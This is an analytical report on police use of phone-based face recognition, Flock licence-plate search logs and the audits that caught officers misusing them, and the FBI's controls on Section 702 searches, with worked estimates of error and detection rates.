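Officers have little say over how the system scores a person, which records it searches or how many results it shows. Patrol officers never controlled these things, but desk analysts had some influence on the outcome, for instance by rejecting a poor image. When the tool moves to the field, this influence goes mostly to the designers and administrators who choose the settings. Bovens and Zouridis are right about this part of the job, even where Lipsky's account holds for the rest.

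Who decides whether the result is correct is disputed. Formally, that decision passes from trained face examiners to the officer. In practice some of it may pass to the software, and the experiments disagree about how much. Much of the disagreement may come from what participants had to go on besides the software. Horowitz and Kahn's participants could barely do the task unaided and had almost no other information, so the machine's output had some influence on them. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's participants also had a written evaluation, and mostly preferred it.

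If that is the reason, officers will defer to the app most when they scan strangers, because they know only what the phone shows them. They will rely more on their own judgement, including their prejudices, with people they already know. Officers are given the app mainly to identify strangers who won't or can't say who they are.

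## What happened when face recognition reached officers' phones?

At the New York desk, a trained examiner reviews the software's candidate list, a colleague checks the result, and the detective gets a name labelled as an investigative lead. The British process is a little looser. Police in England and Wales send an image to a trained operator, who compares it with the Police National Database, a shared library of custody photographs. If the operator sees a match, the second check is done by the investigating officer, who may have no training in comparing faces and has an interest in solving the case. British forces run more than 25,000 of these searches a month, according to the Home Office's factsheet *Police use of facial recognition*.

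Phones and web accounts let officers run face recognition searches without going through a central analyst. In the United States, thousands of officers first did so because a company offered them free trials.

### Clearview's free trials

Until early 2020, almost anyone with a police or government email address could try Clearview AI. A typical trial gave 30 days of unlimited searches of more than 3 billion photographs, which the company had copied from social media and other websites without permission. Clearview urged officers to "run wild" and test the software on friends and relatives. Its marketing emails promised officers that searching often would improve their chances of finding a suspect.

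BuzzFeed News obtained data on Clearview searches from an unnamed source and published its findings in 2021. By February 2020, more than 7,000 people at nearly 2,000 public bodies had run almost 340,000 searches, or just under 50 each. Clearview neither confirmed nor disputed the data. Some of the searches were demonstrations at trade shows or officers looking up colleagues, so the total overstates how often people used Clearview to investigate crimes. Of the bodies on the list, 337 confirmed that their staff had used or tested Clearview, 210 denied it and 1,159 did not answer.

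Denials that officers used face recognition are weak evidence, because another 69 organizations denied it and then found they were wrong. A police captain in Chula Vista, California, insisted that officers could not sign up for a face recognition tool on their own. A few had done so in 2019 to investigate threats against schools, and he admitted that the department would never have known if reporters hadn't asked. Police in Tacoma, Washington, also denied that officers used it, then found that one officer had run nearly 800 searches.

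Clearview was also used at the NYPD, which had a central face recognition desk. That desk normally compared faces only with arrest and parole photographs, but more than 40 people in the department ran over 11,000 Clearview searches, the most of any organization in the data. In Alameda, California, officers kept using Clearview after the city's elected leaders voted to ban face recognition.

After March 2020, Clearview tightened the rules for its trials, requiring a superior's approval and an administrator to monitor use. By 2021 its website also required a case number before each search. Central police desks have similar requirements, but here the company set the rules and could change them. Some police chiefs learned of their officers' searches only because someone leaked data on them to the press.

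### A favour from the fire department

In April 2024, New York police were looking for a young man they accused of throwing a rock at a pro-Israeli protester during a skirmish at Columbia University. The NYPD tightly restricts its detectives' use of face recognition, but a city fire marshal had access to Clearview and ran the search for them, according to a news report republished by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. The search led to a video of a high school graduation, and from there to a student named Zuhdi Ahmed. "Thanks for your help, I'm watching the graduation now," a detective wrote to the marshal, in an email that the trade publication Biometric Update quoted from a court ruling. The marshal later congratulated the detective on catching him.

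A Manhattan judge dismissed the case. According to Internet Cases' *Facial recognition missteps lead to dismissal in New York criminal case*, the grounds were a missed speedy-trial deadline, a failure to disclose records, unauthorised face recognition and improper access to driver records. None of these depends on whether the software identified the right man. The Legal Aid Society, which represented Ahmed, has since sued the fire department for its records on face recognition.

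The NYPD's limits on its own searches had no effect in this case, because a colleague in another department was willing to help and had the same kind of software without those limits. As more agencies get access, detectives have more such colleagues to ask.

### Immigration agents and their local partners

Federal immigration agents have the most powerful phone tool. With Mobile Fortify, an officer from Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) or Customs and Border Protection points a phone at someone's face, and the app returns biographical details and whether the person has a removal order. Illinois and Chicago, which sued over immigration enforcement in January 2026, say agents have made more than 100,000 scans with it. Cox reports that agents have scanned American citizens and that the app misidentified one woman twice.

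Gurmu, Opoti and Mohamed argue in *Black Migrants Bear Brunt of ICE's Facial Recognition Push* (2026) that it is hard to avoid scanning citizens when the purpose of a scan is to learn someone's immigration status. They write about an operation that sent thousands of federal agents to Minnesota early that year. Agents did not know the status of the people they met, so they collected identifying information about both citizens and migrants. The three write as advocates for migrants, but their argument doesn't depend on their politics.

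ICE also seems to give a match far more weight than New York does. Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House homeland security committee, said in 2025 that ICE officials had described a match as a "definitive" determination of a person's status, which an officer could trust over a birth certificate. This is an opponent's account of what officials told him. If it is accurate, an agent alone on the street can treat a match as settling a person's status, while a New York detective, supported by two examiners, must treat it as a lead.

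ICE plans to give a related app, the ICE Task Force Module, to more than 1,200 local police departments in 32 states, according to Raw Story's *Unearthed docs show ICE plans to arm police* (2026), which drew on Cox's reporting. The app would search 250 million federal records. Officers could use it without a warrant, consent or notice, according to Raw Story's *'Recipe for disaster'* (2026). In June 2026, Anderson reported that some local police already had access.

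Nate Wessler of the American Civil Liberties Union, a campaign group, objected that local police have no training in immigration decisions and that the system keeps people's data for 15 years. Keeping the data that long makes it possible to check later whom officers scanned, which is harder in London, where data is deleted immediately, but it also means storing the faces of people who did nothing wrong.

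### Britain's phone scans

Officers in South Wales have used a face recognition app on their phones since 2024, with software from the Japanese company NEC, according to Biometric Update. London's trial began in November 2026, and its 100 officers can compare faces with about a million custody photographs, according to Crow's Nest's *London's Metropolitan Police launched a…* (2026), which summarises a report in The Independent. Computer Weekly puts the trial's budget at about £763,000. The mayor, Sadiq Khan, had confirmed the plan in February when Zoë Garbett, a Green politician, questioned him. At the time, the force still stated on its website that it did not use the technology, according to the London Assembly's *Mayor forced to reveal handheld live facial recognition trial* (2026).

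British police have less freedom to scan faces than ICE officers do. They are meant to scan someone only when they have a reason to speak to that person and can't find out their name another way. The Metropolitan Police also allows scans to help judge whether a detained person is a danger to themselves or others. A match gives the officer a name, but the officer still needs ordinary legal grounds to make an arrest.

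Officers decide whom to stop and when a refusal to answer justifies a scan. A London Assembly page cites a Big Brother Watch finding that people who are not white were almost four times as likely as white people to face a scan in South Wales. The figure alone can't show whether officers chose unfairly whom to scan or had already stopped more people from those groups. In either case, any imbalance in the stops carries over to the app's searches of police records.

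| Tool | Users | Searches | What it searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police National Database | Trained operators across England and Wales | Over 25,000 a month | Custody photographs |
| Clearview free trials, to February 2020 | Over 7,000 people | Almost 340,000 | Over 3 billion web photographs |
| Mobile Fortify | Federal immigration agents | Over 100,000 by January 2026, according to Illinois and Chicago | Several government databases |
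| ICE Task Force Module | Over 1,200 local departments, if the plan goes ahead | Unknown | 250 million federal records |
| London phone trial | 100 officers | Unknown; began in November 2026 | About a million custody photographs |

### How well people compare faces

With all of these tools, someone still has to decide whether two photographs show the same person. People find this surprisingly hard with strangers, though it is easy with faces they know.

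*Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (White, Dunn and colleagues, 2015) tested how accurately people check the software's matches, using a system that screens Australian passport applications for fraud. Participants saw a photograph and a list of similar faces that the software had picked from a large passport database, and had to pick out the same person or decide that nobody matched. Students got more than half of the adult faces wrong. Passport officers who used the system every day did no better. Specialist facial examiners, who had long training and experience, were about 20 percentage points more accurate than both groups.

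On this evidence, using the tool often does not by itself make someone good at reading its results. An officer who has scanned 500 people may feel like an expert but could be about as accurate as a student. The study can't separate the effect of the examiners' training from that of selection, since agencies may pick people who already have a talent for faces.

Phillips, Yates and colleagues (2018), in *Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms*, asked specialists and students to rate how sure they were that each of 20 difficult pairs of photographs showed the same person. Each participant's score was the probability that they rated a matching pair higher than a non-matching pair, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The median forensic examiner scored 0.93 and the median student 0.68, though scores varied widely within every group.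 The specialists could take up to three months and use their own tools, which an officer at a roadside cannot do.

The best algorithm in the study, from 2017, scored 0.96, above the median examiner, and software has improved a great deal since. Averaging an examiner's rating with the best algorithm's was more accurate than averaging two examiners' ratings, presumably because people and software make different mistakes. An examiner can improve on software that is better than any examiner, as long as the examiner judges independently.

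An officer using face recognition on a phone sees the software's answer before judging the match. Carragher and Hancock (2023), in *Simulated automated facial recognition systems as decision-aids in forensic face matching tasks*, ran five experiments in which ordinary people compared faces after seeing the verdict of a highly accurate system. The verdict improved their performance, but they still did worse than the system alone. They missed many of its errors, even on pairs that people usually find easy, and overruled many of its correct answers, so automation bias alone does not explain the results. The experiments suggest that an untrained user's confirmation is a weak safeguard, although the participants, unlike officers in the field, could not question the person being identified.

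Agencies have often given staff access to face recognition before training them. The GAO's *Facial Recognition Services* (2023) found that federal law enforcement agencies ran about 60,000 searches on outside face recognition services before requiring any training. At the FBI, only about 5% of the staff with access to one service had completed the bureau's course.

### Sixty wrong names

Officers in a hypothetical police force make 100,000 phone scans. Of the people they scan, 20% have no photograph in the database, so any match for one of them is wrong. If the software returns a match for 0.3% of these people, the force gets 100,000 × 0.2 × 0.003 = 60 wrong identifications.

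Sixty wrong matches are a small share of the total. If the software finds 99% of the people who are in the database, it also returns 79,200 correct matches, so about one match in 1,300 is wrong. That share depends heavily on whom the officers scan. People who refuse to give the police their name may well have been in custody before, while most passers-by have not. If officers instead scan a group in which 95% are not in the database, the same software, with the same accuracy, returns 285 wrong matches and only 4,950 correct ones, so one match in 18 is wrong.

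A larger database also produces more errors. If a search of one million photographs has a 0.3% chance of falsely matching somebody who is not in the database, a search of 250 million at the same threshold has about a 53% chance. (The formula is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*, where *p* is the chance of a false match in one comparison, here about three in a billion, and *N* is the number of photographs.) This estimate assumes that comparisons are independent, which is not true for real faces, and an agency would normally raise the threshold to compensate. But a higher threshold misses more of the people who are in the database. A city that tests an app on its own custody photographs therefore learns little about how a federal version would perform.

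A specialist's second look would catch some of the wrong matches. Taking White and colleagues as a rough guide, suppose an ordinary officer catches half of them and a specialist 70%. In the original example, the officer would miss 30 wrong matches and the specialist 18. A second specialist would cut this to about five if the two made unrelated mistakes. But their mistakes would probably overlap, because the software has searched a million faces for the one that looks most like the person in the street, and a match that fools one examiner is likely to fool another.

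The specialist will reject some correct matches too. At an assumed 5%, the trade looks very different for the two groups of people scanned.

| Out of 100,000 scans | 20% not in the database | 95% not in the database |
|---|---|---|
| Correct matches | 79,200 | 4,950 |
| Wrong matches | 60 | 285 |
| Wrong matches that a specialist catches | 42 | about 200 |
| Correct matches that a specialist rejects | 3,960 | about 248 |

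If officers scan mostly people who are already in the records, a specialist's check loses 94 correct identifications for each error it catches, and some of those people may go to a police station while somebody works out who they are. If officers scan widely, the check loses little more than one correct identification for each error it catches. A force therefore has a reasonable argument for doing without a specialist if it keeps its scans narrow, but not if it scans strangers in large numbers.

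### From a match to an arrest

A wrong match does the most harm when nobody looks for other evidence. The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (January 2025) examined records from 23 American police departments and found that 15 had arrested people after a face match with no independent evidence linking them to the crime, in most cases against their own rules. In one report, police called an uncorroborated result a "100% match". The Post counted at least eight wrongful arrests nationwide by then, and reported that basic police work, such as checking an alibi or comparing tattoos, would probably have cleared most of those arrested.

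Wrongful arrests involving face recognition have also happened without phone searches. In 2020, Detroit police wrongly arrested Robert Williams for stealing watches after a state police examiner ran the search. The examiner's report warned in capital letters that it was not a positive identification. In February 2023, Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff for a carjacking she had nothing to do with. She was eight months pregnant and spent 10 hours in jail, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Dismisses Lawsuit Against Detroit Officer in Facial Recognition Arrest* (2025). The judge called her arrest troubling but dismissed her suit against the officer.

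In both cases a witness had picked the suspect out of a set of photographs, but this wasn't independent evidence. The software finds the person in the database who looks most like the culprit, so if that person is innocent, the witness sees one close lookalike among several poor ones. Detroit police have since stopped arresting people based solely on a match, or on a line-up that follows directly from one.

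Courts sometimes catch police relying too heavily on a match. In Cleveland, a trial judge threw out evidence in a murder case because police had used a Clearview match to get a search warrant. He compared the match to an anonymous tip, which is not enough by itself to justify a warrant, according to Biometric Update's *Judge throws out Clearview facial recognition match in US murder case*.

Known wrongful arrests are poor evidence against phones in particular, because most of them began with a blurred still from a security camera and a detective who had days to check the result. An officer with a phone usually has a better, closer photograph and can question the person or take another picture. But the officer has only a few minutes to check, and the person most likely to point out a mistake is someone the officer already suspects. A wrong identification in the street may also never become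 known, because it can end after half an hour with an apology and leave no court file for a journalist to find.

### The case for the phone

Khan defends the London trial by arguing that an officer who can identify somebody in the street doesn't have to arrest them to find out their name. This is a serious argument in England and Wales, where the police may arrest a suspect whose name they can't otherwise establish. Without a scan, such a suspect may spend several hours in a cell. A scan can also clear somebody who shares a name with a wanted man before the police take them to the station by mistake.

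Speed helps in other ways. The Home Office's factsheet describes a man who had jumped from a bridge and was barely conscious when officers reached him. They identified him with a scan and passed his medication details to the ambulance service. In another case, the app identified a man who had evaded a European arrest warrant for 13 years. A central desk with staff on call at all hours could perhaps have done the same.

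Phone scans can also reduce detentions overall. In the invented example with 60 wrong identifications, if just one scan in 1,000 saved somebody a trip to the police station, the app would prevent 100 detentions, more than it could wrongly cause. With 285 wrong identifications, about one scan in 350 would have to save somebody the trip.

The most important figure is how often a scan replaces an arrest, but the factsheet doesn't give it. It offers four success stories, with no count of scans, matches or mistakes. Some scans surely do replace arrests. Others are of people the officer would otherwise have let go after a short conversation, so the scan only adds to what the police would have done. This second group includes people who turn out to have old warrants as well as people the app confuses with somebody else.

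London could measure this during its six months by having officers record, before each scan, whether they would arrest the person, ask further questions or do nothing if they didn't have the app. Officers would have an incentive to write "arrest" every time, so somebody would have to compare their answers with how often they arrested people for refusing to give a name before they had the app.

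## Can search logs keep thousands of users in check?

Records of what officers do with a tool help little unless somebody reads them. American police have tested this on a much larger scale than London's phone trial, with roadside cameras that read number plates. The most prominent seller, Atlanta-based Flock Safety, has more than 120,000 cameras and about 140,000 active users, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How rogue officers turned a nationwide camera network into a tool*, a reprint of a Washington Post investigation from August 2026.

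The head of each agency decides which officers get a login. An officer with a login can search for a plate without a warrant or a colleague's consent. Very little can stop an improper search beforehand, so oversight depends almost entirely on the log that Flock keeps of every search.

### What a search returns and what the log shows

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) quotes sales material in which Flock offers police a report of a vehicle's history over any period they choose. In practice, this is a list of when and where cameras recorded the car. Officers can also search by description, such as any white minivan with bumper stickers, or put a plate on a "hot list" and get an alert whenever a camera records it. The Marshall Project (2026), a criminal justice news organisation, notes that the cameras don't track a car continuously, as a GPS device does. But the difference shrinks as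 police add cameras and share more data.

Much of the system's usefulness comes from sharing. In March 2026, police in Texarkana, Arkansas, used Flock to follow a man wanted for rape who had driven from Illinois, and officers stopped him near San Antonio. By the company's own count, Flock cameras help police investigate a million crimes a year.

An officer can use the same search to track a former girlfriend. Marci Bakely, who lives in Georgia, couldn't work out how her ex-boyfriend, Michael Steffman, always knew where she had been. He was the police chief of a small town 15 miles away. Public search logs show that he looked up her plate and her teenage daughter's roughly 600 times, often between midnight and 4 a.m. State investigators arrested him in November 2025 on charges that included stalking, and he died before trial.

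Walsh (2026), in *Texarkana, Texas police ran 305 license plate reader searches*, examined a month of another department's log. The public version gives the time of each search, the officer's reason and how far the search reached, but omits the plates and the officers' identities. Of the 305 searches, 209 went to Flock's national network, and a typical national search reached 1,089 other agencies.

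Seven entries listed "Traffic Infraction" as the reason, although the department had always insisted it didn't use Flock for traffic enforcement. A spokesman suggested these were probably hit-and-runs, but Walsh told him that hit-and-runs had their own category. After checking, the spokesman said that a couple were hit-and-runs, one involved a driver who had thrown a soda can at another car, and the rest came from reports of reckless driving. If he was right, the officers had good reasons for the searches but chose poor labels, which nobody could have learned from the log alone.

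### The trouble with "inv"

Many departments have let officers type anything as the reason for a search. *The IJ Database of ALPR Abuse* (2026), compiled by the Institute for Justice, a law firm that is suing Norfolk, Virginia, over its cameras, describes two years of that city's search log. Three entries, "cj", "stolen" and "inv", accounted for nearly a third of 230,000 searches. One officer repeatedly typed "la la la la" without anyone noticing.

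A typed reason helps a reviewer only if honest and dishonest users tend to write different things. A detective on a burglary case might type "inv", presumably short for "investigation", and so might an officer looking for his ex-wife. A Wisconsin officer charged with misconduct labelled searches for his girlfriend's car as "welfare" checks, according to the criminal complaint.

Software that screens the reasons officers enter for their searches has the same problem. When Flock introduced a filter to block forbidden purposes, officers found that it accepted "hehehe", according to the ACLU (2026). Flock later replaced the text box with a menu of acceptable answers.

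A case number is better evidence, because a reviewer can open the file and look for the car. Jay Stanley of the ACLU argues that requiring one would "make lying harder and detection easier" in a well-managed department. An officer can still search for an ex-wife's plate under the case number of a real burglary, so somebody has to compare the search with the case file. Written justifications, which the FBI also came to require for some of its searches, have the same weakness. They help most when officers expect a supervisor to read them, as with New York's street stops.

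### The odds of catching somebody

If a reviewer reads a random 1% of searches and recognises half of the improper ones in that sample, each improper search has a 0.5% chance of being caught. The 50% recognition rate is generous, given entries like "inv". An officer who makes *n* improper searches has a 1 − 0.995^*n* chance of being caught at least once.

| Improper searches by one officer | Chance of being caught at least once |
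|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% |
| 5 | 2.5% |
| 69 | 29% |
| 600 | 95% |

Jarmarus Brown, a police officer in Orange City, Florida, looked up his ex-girlfriend's licence plate at least 69 times in 2024, according to 404 Media's *Cops Keep Getting Arrested for Using Flock to Stalk People*. A colleague saw the plate on Brown's screen and warned him that he could get in trouble. Brown said he would stop. He later pleaded no contest to unauthorised use of computers and received probation.

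The 600 are Steffman's. The 95% depends on the reviewer being independent, but Steffman was the chief, so any reviewer in his department would have worked for him.

Reading more of the log catches more misuse but takes more staff. To have an even chance of catching an officer who made five improper searches, a reviewer must read about 26% of the log. Atlanta's police ran 115,578 searches in 2026 up to mid-November, and reading 26% of them at 40 a day would have taken more than three full-time reviewers. Even a reviewer who read everything would miss half of the officers who looked up a neighbour once.

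Sampling also hides the repeated searches that reveal a stalker. One search labelled "inv" looks normal, and a 1% sample would include two or more of Brown's 69 searches for the same plate only about 15% of the time. The reviewer would usually see one unremarkable entry or none. A program that reads the whole log can count all 69 without judging whether the stated reason is true, which human reviewers find hard.

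### Georgia in 2026

Flock says it has kept detailed logs since its first day. In *Flock Safety Introduces Audit Assistance* (2026), a feature announcement reprinted by Georgia CEO, the company admitted that checking them had been "manual, tedious, and reactive". The new feature, launched that April at no extra cost, scans every search for activity that is unusual for the agency, such as repeated searches for one plate or bursts of searches at night, and notifies a supervisor.

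Dozens of Georgia officers have since resigned or faced suspension, dismissal or criminal charges, and The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reports that agencies mostly began to discover the misuse after the tool came out. On 25 June, after an internal audit, Albany police asked the state to investigate five officers. The Georgia Bureau of Investigation (2026) arrested all five on 6 July. In Savannah, the tool helped identify six staff who had looked up friends and relatives and let an officer from another agency use the city's cameras, according to *Flock Safety says it will totally be better* (Rankin and Lauer, 2026).

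| Agency | What an audit found | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Albany police | Five officers | All fired and arrested, with 21 counts of misusing plate data between them |
| Savannah police | Six employees, four of them officers | All fired; at least three officers later charged |
| DeKalb County police | Eight employees | All suspended; none fired or charged by August |
| Hall County sheriff | 85 suspicious searches among 758 | At least seven deputies resigned or fired |
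| Atlanta police | 79 questionable searches among 115,578 | Investigation due to end by mid-January 2027 |

The DeKalb figures come from Croft (2026), *Flock camera abuse allegations mount after company rolls out audit tool*. They do not include a DeKalb sergeant who, according to the Institute for Justice, lost his job and was arrested in July.

Georgia's numbers partly reflect its laws. Misusing a plate reader is a crime there, and the state has detectives who will investigate it. In Idaho, a sheriff searched for his wife's car several times a day for weeks, said he had been testing the system's reliability, and resigned without facing charges. Idaho's attorney general said the state had no specific law against misusing a plate reader.

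Most agencies outside Georgia had not checked their search logs. About a quarter of Flock's customers had switched on the free tool by early August 2026, and about a third of its 7,000 police customers had by mid-month. Flock's chief executive, Garrett Langley, said he had hoped state and local lawmakers would make his optional safeguards mandatory, but they hadn't.

On 13 August, about a week after the Post published its investigation, Langley (2026) announced in *Flock Updates Privacy, Accountability, Security, and Transparency Safeguards* that every police customer would have to use the tool by the end of the year. The system will also suspend a user whose searches meet its definition of abnormal until an administrator has reviewed those searches. Officers will have to enter a case code for each search. They can skip the code in an emergency, but the system will flag the search for review.

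Flock also cut the default storage period for new customers' plate data from 30 days to seven. This reduces what an improper search can return, even if nobody reads the log. It does little to stop an officer who searches every day, since he can build up a longer history as he goes.

### What the pattern search misses

Repeated searches are the easiest sign of misuse to detect, so a program that looks for them will tend to miss an officer who searches only once. A single search can still do serious harm. In Texas, a sheriff's deputy searched 83,000 cameras for a woman at the request of her abusive partner, after she had allegedly had a medication abortion.

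Officers can also run improper searches for colleagues. A Hall County deputy resigned after running 10 searches for a co-worker who had no access to the system. The log would have recorded the deputy who ran the searches but not the co-worker who asked for them.

Misuse is even harder to detect when a whole department does it, because the tool compares each user with what is normal for that agency. An officer in Niceville, Florida, who was fired over 192 improper searches, said that "pretty much everybody" in the department used the system improperly. His chief replied that an audit had found only one offender. If the officer was right, a tool that looks for unusual behaviour would have flagged little.

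Sometimes the shared purpose is official. An audit in Columbus, Ohio, found more than 15,000 immigration-related searches among almost 20 million, according to WYSU's *Columbus police says it will stop using Flock technology if asked* (2026). The officers who ran them may have been doing what their supervisors wanted, so the dispute is about whether police should use the cameras for immigration at all. An audit can count such searches only if officers label them honestly.

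New search methods may make logs even harder to audit. Flock is testing a tool that finds people and vehicles by their patterns of movement, without a plate or a name, according to The Next Web's *Flock built an AI tool that lets police search for people*. An audit that looks for repeated plates wouldn't work on these searches.

The tool will also flag innocent officers. A detective who checks a suspect's car every morning produces much the same search pattern as a stalker. Under the new rules, that detective may lose access in the middle of a case until an administrator reviews the alert. If most alerts are false alarms like this, administrators may start clearing them without reading them.

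### "The safeguards worked"

Savannah's mayor, Van Johnson, used those words after the city fired its six employees. Langley makes a similar argument about the whole network. He says Flock "actually found cops that abused their power". David Ulevitch, a partner at one of Flock's investors, called the misuse cases a "nonissue" given how many officers use the system, and said those involved would otherwise have escaped discipline.

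An officer who follows his ex-wife in a patrol car may leave no record, so it is her word against his. If he tracks her through a search tool, the log can settle the question years later. Logs have given prosecutors evidence in many of these cases.

But the log was of little use while nobody was reading it. In August 2025, a judge refused Bakely's request for a restraining order against Steffman because she had no evidence of stalking. The evidence was in the log, which she couldn't access.

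The size of some cases also suggests that nobody was reading many of the logged searches. Katko's *Shively police officer arrested after Flock audit uncovers thousands of unauthorized searches* reports that an automated audit in Shively, Kentucky, found more than 2,000 searches involving the mother of one officer's child. An officer in Lufkin, Texas, faces 100 felony counts after allegedly searching more than 10,000 times for his ex-girlfriend and people she knew. By the formula above, a reviewer who read just 1% of searches and recognised only half of the improper ones would almost certainly have caught somebody with 2,000 improper searches. Either nobody read even that many, or reviewers accepted whatever reason they saw.

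Hall County's sheriff, Gerald Couch, blamed both his own profession and Flock, which he said had provided no audit tools at the outset. Flock replied that the logs had always been available. Both can be true, since agencies could always have checked the logs, but only by hand. Most apparently had no strong reason to try until the tool made checking easy and newspaper coverage embarrassed them.

No one knows how common misuse is. The Post counted 46 officers accused, charged or convicted over Flock searches, about one in 3,000 active users. In Hall County, where 124 people in the department had access, at least seven deputies resigned or lost their jobs. One of them seems to have asked a colleague to search on her behalf, and without her the rate is still about one in 20. The national figure includes only misuse that somebody found, mostly in a period when few agencies were looking, and Hall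 County made the news because it found so much.

Reviews of searches show a similar gap. Hall County's sheriff called 11% of the searches he reviewed suspicious, while Atlanta's police questioned only 0.07%, according to 95.5 WSB's *Atlanta police audit finds majority of Flock searches complied with policy* (2026). Atlanta's officers may behave much better. The two agencies may also have used different tests, since reviewers who accept any plausible reason for a search will find very little wrong. Or Hall County may have reviewed searches that already looked odd.

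The ACLU points out that without knowing how many officers misuse the system, nobody can tell whether the tool catches 95% of them or 5%. An evaluator could measure this by planting various kinds of improper searches in a department's log and counting how many the tool flags. An independent test would be especially useful because Flock keeps its criteria secret, saying that publishing them would help officers avoid detection.

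It is also too early to say whether officers now behave better. Cases continue to appear. *Carrollton police officer placed on leave amid audit on Flock camera activity* (Brown and Freemon, 2026) reports that police in Carrollton, Texas, put an officer on leave during an audit in November 2026. But an audit can uncover old searches, so a rise in cases may mean only that more departments are looking for them. A more useful figure would be the number of improper searches officers made after learning that software was checking their searches.

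### Who may read the log

The search logs are usually read by an administrator inside the department. In some towns this is the police chief, and several chiefs are among those accused of misuse. In Milwaukee, prosecutors charged an internal-affairs detective who had been investigating a colleague's misuse of Flock, and a complaint says he had misused it himself. The August changes don't solve this problem, because the same administrators will decide whether to lift a suspension. *Clocking Flock*, in the security trade publication *Security Management*, notes that many of the new features depend on customers to enforce them.

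Outsiders have found cases that departments had missed. In Jefferson Parish, Louisiana, a reporter's question led the sheriff's office to a deputy who had looked up his former fiancée's plate thousands of times over several years. In Pflugerville, Texas, a resident's records request showed that hundreds of outside agencies had unauthorised access to the city's data, and officials shut down the cameras. Activists in Joplin, Missouri, requested their police department's logs and reported that 85% of searches had a one-word reason and fewer than 3% were linked to a criminal case. They published their findings a day before the city announced that an officer had misused the system, according to Arkansas Grita's *Police investigation finds Joplin officer improperly used surveillance tool*.

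The most ambitious outside effort is Have I Been Flocked, a website that collects police search logs released as public records. Drivers can enter a plate and see who has searched for it, which is how Bakely learned the full extent of Steffman's searches. Van Pelt's *Two Tales of Real-World Flock Abuse*, on the same site, shows that Steffman made 2,707 searches of only 42 plates, including 411 of one plate, and gave only four different reasons.

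Flock has since removed officers' names and plate numbers from the logs it shares across its network, a change van Pelt says the company justified as a matter of "officer safety". This affects police as well as activists. When a search reaches a thousand agencies, any of them could in principle notice that the same officer keeps looking for the same car, but only if the log shows the officer's name and the plate number.

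Publishing the full logs could warn a suspect that detectives are looking for him, or tell a violent husband that police are searching for his wife's car. Flock could reduce both risks by replacing officers' names and plate numbers with codes that stay the same from one search to the next. Van Pelt's site already displays plates this way. Readers would still see that one user had searched for one car 411 times, without learning the identity of the user or the car. But a driver who suspected stalking would need someone to look up the code for her plate.

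Police disclosure has been patchy so far. About 1,500 agencies, roughly a fifth of Flock's police customers, have a public page describing their searches and policy. Milwaukee's police first showed reporters a sample of audit results only after prosecutors had charged an officer, according to FOX6's *Milwaukee police audit shows Flock camera uses, possible misuse*. In Little Rock, Arkansas, even the number of license plate readers, 116, became known through a records request, Carscoops reports.

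Austin has gone further by having its Office of the City Auditor check the police department's own audits. *APD License Plate Reader* found the department's quarterly figures generally accurate, though some were missing or late. The outside check didn't make officers give better reasons for their searches. The Austin Chronicle reported that in one quarter of 2025, more than 20% of the department's searches had neither a case number nor a clear justification, up from 11% and 16% in the last two quarters of 2024.

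## Can a widely shared search tool be brought back under control?

Most police departments have only just begun to read their plate-reader logs. The FBI began reviewing searches earlier, in a database that holds people's private messages. Between 2019 and 2024 it added a series of controls, while lawyers outside the bureau checked its searches and reported violations to a court.

The messages come from surveillance under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, a provision Congress added in 2008. It lets American intelligence agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a separate court order for each target. Messages that Americans send to these foreigners are collected too. The FBI receives only part of the collection, covering about 3.7% of targets in 2024, and its staff can search that part by name, phone number, email address or other keyword.

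The fullest account of the controls is the Justice Department Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Querying Practices* (2025). It reports that most if not all FBI field offices have staff who run these searches. Between 1,500 and 2,500 people ran them in the year to April 2025, after years of tightening controls. The Inspector General did not judge individual searches, and relied on the findings of the department's National Security Division, whose lawyers review the FBI's searches.

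### The legal test and the batch job

The person running a search must be looking for foreign intelligence, have specific facts suggesting that the search will find some, and word it so that it doesn't pull in much else. For example, an agent with evidence that a foreign spy has been emailing an American engineer can search for the engineer's address, but an agent who only wants to know whether there is anything bad about the engineer can't.

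The department's lawyers found few problems in the first several years. From about 2016 they found more and more searches that failed the test, often because staff misunderstood it. Many of these came from batch jobs, in which a user enters a list of search terms and gives one reason for all of them, so one bad decision can produce thousands of improper searches. In one case staff searched for the names of more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. In another they searched for a list of people arrested in connection with the protests and unrest of summer 2020.

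Other improper searches were accidents. One FBI system let staff search many databases at once and included Section 702 data unless the user excluded it. The bureau had chosen this default so that nobody would miss a threat. As a result, staff searched private messages without intending to, and sometimes without knowing it.

In 2018 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which supervises the programme, ruled that the FBI's search rules, as its staff applied them, violated the statute and the Constitution's ban on unreasonable searches.

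### What each control did

The FBI started in 2019 by requiring anyone who searched for an American to give a written reason before seeing the results, but the system offered a menu of ready-made reasons. In 2021 the court doubted that picking from a menu amounted to a statement of facts, and the FBI switched to a free-text box that autumn. Flock has since switched from a text box to a menu because officers were typing nonsense. Either format can fail, but the FBI's text box had the advantage that lawyers read samples of what people typed. Some FBI staff still found ways to open results without giving a reason, so since September 2023 staff have had to give one before the search runs.

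The share of reviewed searches that failed the legal test fell from about 9.4% in 2021 to 3.1% in 2022, and to below 1% in the year after April 2024. The Inspector General thinks having staff write down their reasons probably helped, because it made them consider the test before searching and gave reviewers something to check. But the FBI introduced so many controls in a few years that nobody can say how much each one contributed.

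The second control was an Office of Internal Auditing, which Attorney General William Barr authorised in 2020. Its first audit found that 82% of a sample of searches met the legal test. Its second, covering searches from July 2021 to March 2022, found 96%. These audits mostly measured the effect of other reforms, but the Inspector General credits the office with useful work of its own, including a dashboard that lets field office lawyers see their colleagues' searches in near real time.

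In summer 2021 the FBI reversed the default so that searches excluded Section 702 data unless the user chose to include it. The Inspector General found that this had a "major impact" because it ended most accidental searches. The court reported a "precipitous decline" in searches about Americans within months and saw no other apparent explanation. The change probably did little to hinder investigators, since it mainly removed searches of messages nobody had meant to look at. The system can also remind users that they are excluding the data.

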